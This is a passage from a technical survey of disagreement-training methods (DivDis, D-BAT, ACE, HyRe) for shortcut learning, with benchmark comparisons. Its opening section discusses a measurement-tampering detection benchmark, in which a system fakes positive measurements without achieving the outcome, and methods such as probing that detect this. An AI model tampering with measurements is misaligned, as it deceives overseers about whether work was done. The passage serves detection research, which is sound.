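Daniels and colleagues used ACE with a bound of 0.1, which equals the true mix rate on the first dataset and is below it on the second. They also relied on the rules conflicting in only one direction. A system that has achieved the outcome does not need to fake the measurements, so whenever the rules disagree, the measurements are positive and the outcome is bad. ACE therefore trained one head to answer "no" and the other to answer "yes" on every selected input. The "no" head is the one that should learn the intended rule,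 so no untrusted labels are needed to choose between them.

The score was the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, averaged over eight random seeds. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. One baseline learned to recognize good outcomes from the trusted set alone, and the other used a prediction of whether all the measurements would be positive. ACE and DivDis both beat these baselines, and ACE did better than DivDis.

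The best specialized method was *probing for evidence of tampering*. It trains a classifier to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted cases whose measurements contradict each other. Such contradictions can result from failed tampering, and the classifier can then recognize successful tampering by its similarity to the failed attempts. The method scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came close only on the diamonds.

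(Roger and colleagues had reported only 0.95 and 0.86 for probing. Daniels and colleagues suspect small differences in the starting model and the order of the data, and warn against comparing scores between the two papers.)

Probing has an advantage because it uses the untrusted measurements, which ACE and DivDis ignore when they train their heads. Daniels and colleagues argue that disagreement could therefore help against a system too capable to leave failed attempts behind. The experiment doesn't test this, because 15% of the untrusted diamond examples have contradictory measurements and probing could learn from all of them. A version of the dataset without those examples would be a better test. The benchmark's methods start from a language model trained to predict the measurements, including untrusted ones, so ACE may have benefited from them indirectly.

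The untrusted cases are also harder than the trusted ones, so heads could disagree on them just because of the difficulty. Roger and colleagues wrote the trusted stories in deliberately simple English. They built the trusted diamond programs from 29 easy templates and added 76 harder ones for the untrusted set. ACE's good score on the diamonds suggests that this wasn't a serious problem there.

In both datasets, the researchers made sure that the untrusted set contained successful tampering, but a developer can't be sure that their own untrusted data does. If a system started to tamper only after deployment, "the diamond is there" and "the measurements are positive" would agree on all the data available beforehand, and the heads would have no fake positives to disagree about.

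## Choosing one head, or using them all

In the tampering experiments, ACE's loss determined in advance which head should learn the intended rule. DivDis treats its heads alike, so the user has to pick one after training, which is the method's second stage.

### Three ways to pick a head

Lee and colleagues mostly use *active querying*, in which the user labels the target inputs on which the heads differ most. For each target input $x$, the algorithm adds up the distances between the heads' predictions,

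$$\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|,$$

and the user labels the $m$ inputs with the highest totals. The head with the highest accuracy on those inputs wins. Most of their experiments used 16 labels.

With two classes and two heads that contradict each other, every such label counts for one head and against the other. With more heads, the total disagreement is largest when confident heads split evenly. If four heads split two-two, four pairs disagree, compared with three pairs in a three-one split, so a label for the top-ranked input can count against half of the heads. But the algorithm picks all $m$ inputs together, and they may be near-duplicates that split the heads in the same way.

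A simpler option is to label random target inputs. The user can do this before training, because the choice of inputs doesn't depend on the heads, but many of the labels don't help choose between the heads. At a mix rate of 0.1, about nine in ten are for inputs such as ordinary cows on grass, which both heads classify correctly.

The last option needs no target labels. It uses Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a network's answer. On a training image from MNIST-CIFAR, both heads gave the same label, but one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. Someone who knows that the vehicle matters can choose a head using that one image. Lee and colleagues suggest automating the comparison for image datasets with object outlines. Heat maps are less promising when both rules use the same part of the image, as in colored MNIST,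 where a digit's color and shape occupy the same pixels.

### Tests with few labels

On MNIST-CIFAR, one actively chosen label was enough to find the better of two heads. Random labeling also worked, with about 32 labels.

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two other ways of using a few target labels on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, with budgets of 4 to 128 labels. One baseline added the labeled examples, all from the minority groups, to the training set and ran ERM. The other trained a network by ERM and retrained only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. DivDis had higher worst-group accuracy with 4 labels than either baseline had with 128. Even when the examples to label were chosen at random, DivDis needed far fewer labels than the baselines.

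The comparison is fair in terms of labels but not data in general, because only DivDis also trained on the unlabeled target images. But unlike DivDis, both baselines needed to know which group each labeled example belonged to. DivDis also uses its labels for an easier task, since it only has to choose between two finished classifiers, while the baselines have to learn a new rule.

Choosing well doesn't help if all the candidates are bad. When Lee and colleagues applied the same selection step to an ordinary two-member ensemble on Waterbirds-CC, the chosen member reached a worst-group accuracy of 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis.

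### How many random labels are needed

Lee and colleagues also prove a bound for random labeling. Let the $N$ heads have target error rates $l_1 \le l_2 \le \dots \le l_N$, and let $\Delta = l_2 - l_1$ be the gap between the best and second-best heads. The user measures each head's error rate $\hat{l}_i$ on $m$ random labeled inputs and picks the head with the lowest one.

If every measured rate is within $\Delta/2$ of the true one, the user picks the best head, because its measured rate is then at most halfway up the gap and every other head's is at least halfway up. (An exact tie at the midpoint has no effect on the bound.) So a wrong choice requires at least one measurement to be off by $\Delta/2$ or more. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, limits the chance of this for one head:

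$$P\left( |\hat{l}_i - l_i| \ge \tfrac{\Delta}{2} \right) \le 2 \exp\left( -\frac{m \Delta^2}{2} \right).$$

Adding up the chances for all $N$ heads gives at most $2N \exp(-m\Delta^2/2)$. Setting this equal to the acceptable risk $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m = \frac{2 \ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}.$$

For two heads whose error rates differ by 0.5 and a 5% risk, this is $8 \ln 80 \approx 35.1$, so 36 labels are enough. (The published proof calls the event of a wrong choice a superset of the event that some measurement is far off. It should be a subset, as the argument above requires.)

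The number of labels needed depends much more on the gap between the heads' error rates than on the number of heads. Choosing among 20 heads with the same gap takes only 54 labels, while choosing between two heads whose error rates differ by 0.1 takes 877, although picking the worse one then adds less error.

The bound is conservative. Suppose one head is always right and the other is wrong on half of the inputs. Labeling a single input on which they disagree is enough to identify the better head, and five randomly chosen inputs will include one with 97% probability.

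The bound doesn't cover active querying, because Hoeffding's inequality requires random draws from the target data. A head's accuracy on the inputs with the strongest disagreement may be very different from its accuracy overall. For example, the animal head might confidently mistake some long-legged brown calves on grass for camels. The background head labels them correctly, so if these calves fill the top 16 places, the user picks the background head even though the animal head is better on the other photographs. A user with two heads could avoid this by drawing inputs at random from all those on which the heads disagree. The head that is more accurate overall is also more accurate on that set, and the user doesn't have to label inputs on which the heads agree.

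### Choosing penalty weights and stopping times

Before picking a head, the user has to set the penalty weights and decide when to stop training. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on Waterbirds and CelebA with a grid of values for $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. For each setting, they measured average accuracy on held-out source data and both average and worst-group accuracy on target data. The three measures rose and fell together, so Lee and colleagues conclude that a user can tune DivDis with source labels alone.

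They ran these grids on the ordinary versions of the datasets, in which the correlation is incomplete. Held-out source data from ordinary Waterbirds include some landbirds on water, which a head that relies on the background gets wrong. Under complete correlation, that head would have perfect source accuracy, so source accuracy could only rule out settings in which the penalty has kept the heads from fitting the labels. Daniels and colleagues raise this objection and find no principled criterion for model selection in either DivDis or D-BAT.

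Pagliardini and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using labels that many users wouldn't have. On their three natural datasets, they tried six or seven values, each ten times the last, and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy, averaged over both models. A user with labels for all 1,199 evenly mixed Waterbirds validation images could train on them instead. The oracle selection used by Benoit and colleagues is a reasonable way to compare the best results possible with different losses, but it gives an upper limit on what a user would get without showing how to reach it.

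Daniels and colleagues propose a criterion that needs no target labels. They add the classification loss on held-out source data to the disagreement loss on held-out target data, always with a weight of 1, and choose the settings and the stopping time with the lowest total. To test it, they measured how well validation loss tracked test error on five datasets with complete correlation:

| Validation loss used | ACE | DivDis | D-BAT |
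|---|---|---|---|
| source and target | almost perfect correlation | depends on the mix rate | depends on the mix rate |
| source only | negative correlation | about none | strong correlation |

The total loss worked for DivDis and D-BAT when the mix rate suited their losses. The source loss was uninformative for DivDis, contrary to what Lee and colleagues found on data with exceptions. For ACE, a lower source loss went with a higher test error, probably because heads that rely on the easiest feature fit the source labels best.

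For a user without target labels, the total loss with ACE is the best supported of these options. It shares the limits of the disagreement loss, which can be low for heads that differ because of an irrelevant feature. The five datasets hardly tested this problem, because each had two clear rules to find. Daniels and colleagues also used test labels to decide which head to score on which rule, so their criterion replaces labels for tuning but not for choosing a head.

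A user who is going to label some target inputs could also use those labels to choose the settings. The bound above holds for any fixed list of classifiers, including heads from different training runs. The Waterbirds grid for DivDis had 16 combinations of weights, giving 32 heads. If the best head's error rate is at least 0.5 below every other head's, labeling 58 randomly chosen inputs is enough to find it. More often, several settings would be about equally good, and 1,431 labels would be enough to find a head whose error rate is within 0.1 of the best. Both figures allow a 5% risk of failure.

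### Averaging the heads

A user who can't choose one head can average the heads' probabilities. If the animal head gives "cow" a probability of 90% for a cow in a desert and the background head gives it 10%, the average is 50%. This is a poor prediction, but it correctly reflects that the source data don't determine the label.

Pagliardini and colleagues compared the average of two D-BAT models with the single model that had the higher validation accuracy. Averaging lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on both Waterbirds and Camelyon17, and by 2.9 points on Camelyon17 when the target data came from a different hospital than the test data. On Office-Home, averaging raised accuracy by 1.6 points. Averaging two ordinary ERM models produced the same gain there, so the gain comes from averaging rather than disagreement.

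### Disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

An average near even odds can also warn the user that an input is unfamiliar. Pagliardini and colleagues first tested this by training pairs of small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones. For D-BAT, the target data were the digits 2 to 9 and some randomly cropped images. They then measured the pair's uncertainty on artificial images of the form

$$t \cdot (\text{image of a 1}) + (1 - t) \cdot (\text{image of a 0}), \qquad -1 \le t \le 2.$$

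At $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ these are ordinary digits. Values in between blend the two, and values outside that range subtract one digit from an exaggerated version of the other. A good classifier should be certain only near 0 and 1. Ordinary pairs were uncertain about the blends near their decision boundary but confident about the images outside the range. D-BAT pairs were uncertain about those too, with the same 99% test accuracy. Their uncertainty varied a lot between the 20 runs, which Pagliardini and colleagues attribute to the many ways two models can disagree.

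The second test used sets of four ResNet-18 networks trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five classes as target data. The test images came from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Ordinary ensembles gave many of these unfamiliar images a class probability above 0.9. So did Monte Carlo dropout, which gets several predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its units. Most of D-BAT's probabilities were below 0.7. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2% for D-BAT, 92% for the ordinary ensemble and 90.4% for dropout.

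These results are good evidence that disagreement training reduces overconfidence with little loss of accuracy. But in both tests, D-BAT was trained on unlabeled pictures of unfamiliar things, and the other methods weren't. An ordinary ensemble trained to give even odds on the same pictures would have been a more informative comparison. Even a model that reverses its answer on anything unfamiliar would do well in these tests.

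Low confidence in the average can have two causes, which a user may want to separate. The heads may contradict each other, or each of them may be unsure. With $H$ for entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in a set of probabilities, and $\bar{p}$ for the average of the $K$ heads' predictions, the part due to disagreement is

$$H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k).$$

For the desert cow above, this is $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$ nats. If both heads gave even odds, the averaged prediction would be the same, but this difference would be zero.

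*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to increase this quantity on blurred images. It classifies satellite images with spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses and can run on very little power. It first trains and freezes the network, then adds five small heads. During training, each image has a 30% chance of being blurred. The heads learn the correct labels for the sharp images and are rewarded for disagreeing on the blurred ones.

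The method uses blur because, in a trial with five separately trained networks, strong blur raised their disagreement, by the formula above, from 0.023 to 0.288 nats while keeping the pictures' rough layout. In the main experiments, three networks with five heads each matched or beat five complete networks at detecting pictures from two other satellite and aerial collections. They estimated uncertainty with about 38% fewer parameters and 40% fewer passes through a full network, and needed no outside data.

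### Reweighting the heads from a few labels

Between choosing one head and averaging them all equally, a user can give each head a weight based on a few labels. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, call their version HyRe. If head $k$ makes $L_k$ errors on the labeled examples, its weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}.$$

Suppose the two heads disagree on a labeled photo of a cow in a desert, and the animal head matches the label while the background head does not. The animal head's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and after three such labels it reaches 0.95. DivDis would drop the background head after the first label, which is faster but gives no protection if that photo is mislabeled.

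The formula is a form of Bayesian updating that counts errors instead of using probabilities, which limits the effect of any one example. When Lee, Williams and colleagues used cross-entropy instead, a single confident mistake could nearly eliminate a head, and accuracy on one test after ten labels fell from 71.3% to 62.3%.

HyRe builds each head from two small networks, one trainable and one with random weights that never change, and adds their outputs. Training adjusts the trainable network so that the sum fits the labels. Away from the labeled data, nothing makes the trainable network cancel the random one, so the heads give different answers there without a disagreement loss or unlabeled data. An appendix contrasts this with DivDis but incorrectly states that DivDis maximizes mutual information, when it minimizes it. Lee, Williams and colleagues report that disagreement losses often gave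 diverse but inaccurate heads in early experiments, though they give no figures.

Their main application is reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. People want different things, so several scoring rules can fit the same pooled ratings. Adding 100 heads to a model with 2 billion parameters increased its size by 0.03%. On RewardBench, a collection of tests for such models, accuracy was as follows, with the labels counted separately for each test set:

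| | 2-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe, 1 label | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe, 5 labels | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| HyRe, 10 labels | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| best weights, chosen with test labels | 93.1% | 97.2% |

One label made the smaller model slightly less accurate, and it needed five to match its original accuracy. The last row shows that some combinations of the heads were much better than those found using a few labels.

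Choosing the labels actively made little difference here. After 40 labels, accuracy on RewardBench was 88.8% with random labels and 89.0% or 89.8% with two active methods. But on MNIST-CIFAR, active choice cut the number of labels needed from about 32 to one. A plausible explanation is that DivDis has two heads that contradict each other, so one well-chosen label is enough to choose between them, while HyRe has 100 heads that differ in many small ways.

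Reweighting also can't produce a rule that none of the heads has learned. On Camelyon17, HyRe raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. On four other datasets with natural shifts, including wildlife photographs and online comments, it gave no meaningful improvement over equal weights. Lee, Williams and colleagues suspect that the heads didn't cover the behavior these datasets required. Random differences between heads don't depend on the target data, so nothing pushes a head to stop using a shortcut that the others share. The weighting formula works with any set of heads, however, so a user could apply it to heads from DivDis or ACE.

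## Results on Waterbirds, CelebA and other benchmarks

Disagreement training helps most when the spurious feature predicts every source label. On Waterbirds-CC, Lee and colleagues used 16 target labels to choose a DivDis head, which reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 7.0% for ERM. They also compared DivDis with two methods designed for incomplete correlations.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) puts the most weight on whichever labeled group currently has the highest training loss. JTT ("Just Train Twice") trains one model briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. On ordinary Waterbirds, both methods can give extra weight to the 240 birds on unusual backgrounds. Waterbirds-CC contains no such birds, and its two remaining groups are the two classes. Group DRO can therefore only rebalance landbirds against waterbirds,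 and any mistakes the first JTT model makes will be on birds with their usual backgrounds.

Pagliardini and colleagues raise the same objection to JTT and to Learning from Failure (LfF), which trains a biased model alongside a second model that concentrates on the biased one's errors. They also tested a method that searches a trained network for a smaller, unbiased subnetwork. When the paired digits were completely correlated, its subnetworks did no better than chance. The full network made no use of the harder digit, so no part of it contained the intended rule.

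### Scores under complete correlation

Lee and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies. The four middle rows are the CelebA-CC tasks, with the spurious attribute in parentheses:

| Task | Random guessing | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 50.0% | 7.0% | 26.5% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| mouth slightly open (lipstick) | 50.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
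| attractive (smiling) | 50.0% | 41.1% | 59.8% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 50.0% | 71.9% | 34.0% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| heavy makeup (big lips) | 50.0% | 23.0% | 49.3% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC | 33.3% | 22.8% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis scores highest on five of the six tasks, four of them by more than 20 points. On MultiNLI-CC, its average accuracy of 79.9% is close to JTT's 80.0% and Group DRO's 79.1%, and it does better only on the sentence pairs that contradict the shortcut.

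The comparison favors DivDis because only DivDis used unlabeled target data and a few target labels. Lee and colleagues call it a naive point of comparison and expected the other methods to fail. It shows that reweighting can't solve this problem, but it is weak evidence of how well DivDis uses its extra data. The label-budget experiment described earlier is a fairer test because both baselines there also received target labels.

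On the wavy-hair task, however, DivDis scored below ERM, both on the worst group (67.1% against 71.9%) and on average (80.6% against 87.0%). ERM must have relied mostly on hair to score this well. DivDis probably did worse because it trains both heads together to disagree, so neither has to stay close to the rule that ERM would have found. When that rule is nearly right, the better head can end up worse than the ERM model. D-BAT would have kept the ERM model as one of its candidates.

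(The paper gives two sets of JTT scores for the first two CelebA-CC tasks. One table has 51.2% and 59.8%, as above, while another has 26.5% and 51.2%. The second pair matches the first table's scores for Waterbirds-CC and the mouth task, and so do the averages, so the numbers probably slipped by one column. DivDis is ahead with either set.)

Ordinary ensembles did little better than the single-model methods on Waterbirds-CC. Two independently trained networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, and two networks trained with the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues had 33.4%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 7.0% for ERM, because each member of an ordinary ensemble is an ERM model. Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference. Benoit and colleagues got 30.1% for ERM on the same task, much closer to the ensemble's score. DivDis gains about 75 points over the 7.0% ERM score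 but only 48 over the ensemble, and the smaller figure seems the safer estimate.

### Paired images and collages

On MNIST-CIFAR with a complete correlation, ERM, Group DRO and JTT all stayed at 50%, while DivDis exceeded 75%. D-BAT achieved a similar result on this task, 73.3%. Lee and colleagues then made the source data gradually more like the target data, and the other methods caught up as the number of exceptions to the correlation grew.

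The collages of four pictures allow a comparison with the gradient penalty, which needs no target data. Each score below is the accuracy of the network or head that followed that picture best:

| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, 16 networks, published scores | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 networks, rerun | 99.7% | 86.3% | 65.9% | 60.8% |
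| DivDis, four heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 networks, larger images | 99.8% | 49.6% | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| DivDis, four heads, larger images | 96.5% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 52.7% |

Lee and colleagues conclude from the published scores that four DivDis heads are competitive with 16 separate networks. In their own rerun, however, the 16 networks beat DivDis by 11 points on the house number and 7 on the photograph. DivDis still needs far less compute. The gradient method also failed when its networks shared their lower layers, scoring about 50% on every picture except the digit.

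Once the images were twice as tall and wide, the gradient method found only the digit, while DivDis scored about as well as before. This fits the earlier point that orthogonal gradients are easy to achieve in many dimensions. DivDis computes its disagreement loss on predictions, so the loss doesn't depend directly on the number of pixels.

### Ordinary Waterbirds and CelebA

The original datasets keep their minority examples, so reweighting methods have something to work with. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with published results for LfF, JTT and CVaR DRO, which minimizes the average loss over the hardest share of the training examples. They list each method's worst-group accuracy twice. For the first figure, the researchers chose settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels on held-out data. For the second, they used average accuracy, which requires only ordinary labels:

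| Dataset and tuning | DivDis | JTT | LfF | CVaR DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, tuned with group labels | 85.6% | 86.7% | 78.0% | 75.9% |
| Waterbirds, tuned without | 81.0% | 62.5% | 44.1% | 62.0% |
| CelebA, tuned with group labels | 55.0% | 81.1% | 77.2% | 64.4% |
| CelebA, tuned without | 55.0% | 40.6% | 24.4% | 36.1% |

With group labels for tuning, JTT beats DivDis slightly on Waterbirds and by 26 points on CelebA. Without them, DivDis does better on both. JTT depends on when its first model stops training, because a model that trains too long learns to classify the minority examples correctly too. Average accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop, because it hardly changes when the model does badly on a small group.

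DivDis needs less information for tuning, but its score of 55.0% on CelebA is still poor, and the group sizes suggest why. A pure gender rule gets only 55% of the training labels right, so a head that fits the labels can't use it. The more plausible shortcut is "blond woman", which is wrong only about blond men. In the validation set, "blond" and "blond woman" differ on 182 of 19,867 portraits, a mix rate of 0.9%. According to the formula of Daniels and colleagues, the DivDis loss suits this pair only at a mix rate of about 25%, so it rewards heads for disagreeing on many portraits that both rules label the same way.

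The test set also has only 180 portraits of blond men. If they were the worst group, a score of 55% would have a standard error of nearly four points from sampling alone. That is too small to explain the gap to JTT, but large enough to affect close comparisons on this dataset.

Minority examples helped DivDis surprisingly little on Waterbirds. It scored 82.4% without any of them, which is between its two scores on the original dataset.

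### Why 88.7% for D-BAT is a different kind of score

Pagliardini and colleagues report an average test accuracy of 88.7% for D-BAT on Waterbirds, compared with 86.0% for ERM. The D-BAT figure is higher than any DivDis score, but it does not measure worst-group accuracy. Waterbirds on land make up about 11% of the test images, so a classifier that got all of them wrong and everything else right would also average about 89%, with a worst-group accuracy of zero.

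*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports both average and worst-group accuracy for the same models. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 85.8% and scored 57.3% on the worst group. Retraining on rebalanced data raised average accuracy by about three points, to 88.9%, and worst-group accuracy by 23.5 points, to 80.8%. D-BAT's 2.7-point gain in average accuracy could therefore come with a large improvement on the worst group or with none.

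In reruns by Benoit and colleagues, D-BAT's second model had a worst-group accuracy of 59.1% on Waterbirds, about the same as ERM in other papers. But on Waterbirds-CC, it scored more than twice as high as ERM. D-BAT therefore clearly helps under complete correlation, but its benefit on the original dataset is not obvious.

### The same methods in different papers

Four groups of researchers measured worst-group accuracy for at least one of these methods on the original Waterbirds:

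| Experiments by | ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | – | – | 85.6% or 81.0% |
| Benoit and colleagues | – | 59.1% | 81.3% |
| Daniels and colleagues | 51.1% | 33.1% | 67.7% |
| Rubinstein and colleagues | 76.5% | 78.3% | 87.2% |

Reported scores differ between papers by up to 20 points for DivDis and 45 for D-BAT. Even the ERM scores differ by 25 points, so subtracting one paper's baseline from another paper's result would be misleading.

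Rubinstein and colleagues' strong ERM score is probably due to their vision transformer. The other three groups used a ResNet-50, so the architecture can't explain why DivDis scored so much lower for Daniels and colleagues than for Lee and colleagues.

Training length may explain the difference in DivDis results. Daniels and colleagues trained for five epochs, while Benoit and colleagues trained DivDis for 100. Daniels and colleagues' ERM score of 51.1% is only moderately below the 57.3% that Kumar reports and the 60.0% from the dataset's creators, so five epochs seem to be nearly enough for ordinary training. DivDis may need longer because, in the quadrant task, its heads first learned the same rule and separated only later. A short run could end before they have fully separated.

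The researchers also used different information to choose their settings. Lee and colleagues used target labels, with or without group labels, and adding the group labels raised their result by 4.6 points. Daniels and colleagues used no target labels and chose DivDis settings by the total loss on held-out source and target data. Their results also vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points for DivDis. Shorter training, less informed tuning and chance could plausibly produce the whole gap together, but no experiment separates their effects.

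Benoit and colleagues' lower DivDis score on Waterbirds-CC may come from the changes to augmentation and data described earlier. Using an oracle to select the better head, instead of a few labels, should have raised the score.

### Why D-BAT did so badly in one rerun

The largest discrepancy is for D-BAT. Even its average accuracy was only 60.2% in the rerun by Daniels and colleagues, compared with an average of 88.7% on the same dataset in the original paper.

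Training length again differed greatly. Pagliardini and colleagues trained for 300 epochs, or about 1.4 million training images, counting repeats. Daniels and colleagues trained each D-BAT model for 2.5 epochs, or about 12,000 images.

The penalty weight $\alpha$ is an even more likely cause. Daniels and colleagues used 0.15, which is 1,500 times the $10^{-4}$ that worked best for Pagliardini and colleagues. Take the landbirds on water, which make up 3.8% of the source images and 39% of the target images. Suppose the first model labels one of them correctly and with certainty. By the formula for inputs that occur in both datasets, the second model's total loss is then lowest when it gives the correct label a probability of

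$$\frac{0.038}{0.038 + 0.15 \times 0.39} \approx 0.40.$$

The second model should therefore get the bird wrong. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the probability would be 99.9%. For waterbirds on land, a weight of 0.15 gives 0.41.

This matters because ordinary training on the original dataset doesn't produce a model that relies purely on the background. Kumar's ERM model labels 78% of landbirds on water correctly, and a second D-BAT model with a large penalty weight would learn to mislabel many of those. If the first model relied only on the background, it would be wrong about all these birds, and contradicting it would give the right answer.

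Another experiment by Daniels and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained one classifier on bird labels and the other on background labels, which a user would rarely have. D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, and its worst-group accuracy from 33.1% to 50.3%. Daniels and colleagues suggest that the model trained on background labels learned a cleaner background rule, so training the other model to disagree with it more reliably produced a bird classifier. The same labels made almost no difference to DivDis, whose worst-group accuracy went from 67.7% to 66.9%.

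The scoring may have lowered D-BAT's result further. Daniels and colleagues used test labels to match one classifier to the bird and the other to the background. D-BAT's first model is an ERM model, so a user who kept the better bird classifier should do about as well as ERM with the same training. D-BAT's score was 18 points below ERM's, which suggests that shorter training weakened the first model or that the second model was often matched to the bird. The standard deviation of 23.4 points is consistent with a mix of good and bad runs.

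In the same rerun, ACE with a bound of 0.5 had the highest worst-group accuracy, 70.9%, but its three-point lead over DivDis is within the variation between runs. Its lead was much clearer on the background, which its other head identified with 90.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for DivDis. ACE with a bound of 0.1 scored 53.9% on the worst group, hardly more than ERM.

### Tumors in images from new hospitals

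On Camelyon17, Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with published scores of five methods that also use unlabeled images:

| Method | What it does with unlabeled images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Label | trains on the model's own confident predictions | 67.7% |
| DANN | makes source and target features hard to tell apart | 68.4% |
| FixMatch | trains strongly altered images to get the same label as lightly altered ones | 71.0% |
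| CORAL | matches the statistics of source and target features | 77.9% |
| NoisyStudent | trains a new model on an earlier model's labels, with added noise | 86.7% |
| DivDis | makes two heads disagree | 90.4% |

D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabeled images from the test hospital. A related method by Teney and colleagues, which diversifies models through their gradients, reached 82.5%.

These are good results for disagreement training, but the comparisons with baselines call for caution. Pagliardini and colleagues got 80.3% from ERM with a ResNet-50, which is better than four of the five methods in the table. DivDis used a different network, a DenseNet-121, which may explain part of D-BAT's lead over it. DivDis beats NoisyStudent, the strongest competitor, by 3.7 points, but it isn't clear how much of that lead comes from disagreement and how much from having two heads to choose from.

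### Chest X-rays with drains

The chest X-rays test a shortcut that arose naturally. Lee and colleagues trained two DivDis heads to detect a collapsed lung and measured performance separately for patients with and without a drain. The AUC is the same ranking measure as the AUROC in the tampering experiments:

| Method | Accuracy | AUC, all patients | AUC, drain present | AUC, no drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
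| ERM | 88.3% | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| Pseudo-Label | 89.8% | 0.835 | 0.904 | 0.721 |
| DivDis | 93.4% | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.737 |

Of the methods compared, DivDis did best on patients without a drain, the group that matters most. It did very slightly worse on patients with one, as one would expect if the chosen head relied less on the drain. But the gap between the two groups only fell from 0.187 with ERM to 0.165 with DivDis.

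Most of the five-point rise in accuracy probably comes from a better cutoff between healthy and ill. The cutoff affects accuracy but not AUC, which measures only how well the classifier ranks the images, and overall AUC rose by just 0.008. Pseudo-labeling achieved nearly all of that AUC gain without any disagreement.

The experiment also required knowing the shortcut in advance, because Lee and colleagues selected the unlabeled X-rays so that half showed a drain. A hospital that knew which X-rays showed drains could use that information directly, for example by giving untreated patients more weight in training.

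### Everyday objects

On Office-Home, D-BAT did slightly better than ERM, scoring 51.1% against 50.4% for the better single model and 52.7% against 52.0% for the average of two models. Pagliardini and colleagues also averaged up to five models and found that D-BAT's ensembles stayed ahead of ordinary ones on both Office-Home and Waterbirds.

### Waterbirds in 2025 and 2026

Kumar's method finds the minority examples in Waterbirds without group labels or unlabeled data. It starts from an ordinary trained model, which classifies most images by a shared rule but has memorized the exceptions. Kumar reasons that memorized predictions should change more easily when the image is altered, so the method blurs each training image, runs it through the model again and flags it if the predicted label changes.

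The blur changed the prediction for about 70% of the images in each minority group but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The method flagged 462 images, of which 169 belonged to a minority group. Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and trained a new model, sampling the four sets equally often. The false alarms did little harm, since they only made some majority-group images appear more often in training.

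The resulting 80.8% is best compared with other methods by the information each one uses. These are worst-group accuracies on the original Waterbirds:

| Method | Worst group | Group labels | Unlabeled target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | for tuning | no |
| JTT | 62.5% | none | no |
| DivDis | 85.6% | for tuning | yes |
| DivDis | 81.0% | none | yes |
| ACE, bound of 0.5 (2025) | 70.9% | none | yes |
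| Blurring and rebalancing (2026) | 80.8% | none | no |
| Rebalancing by true groups (2026) | 85.8% | every training image | no |

DivDis also used target labels to tune its settings and pick a head, and the ACE experiment used test labels to match the heads to the two rules. Blurring scores nearly as well as DivDis without group labels, and it needs neither target images nor a choice between heads. Kumar tested it on only one dataset with one random seed, so its score is less certain than the others. Still, disagreement training no longer seems necessary for a good result on the original Waterbirds.

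Blurring wouldn't help on Waterbirds-CC. A model might still memorize some odd images there, but the training set has no landbirds on water, and rebalancing can't create them.

On CelebA, the 82.6% that SAGE reached in 2026 with generated images also came from rebalancing.
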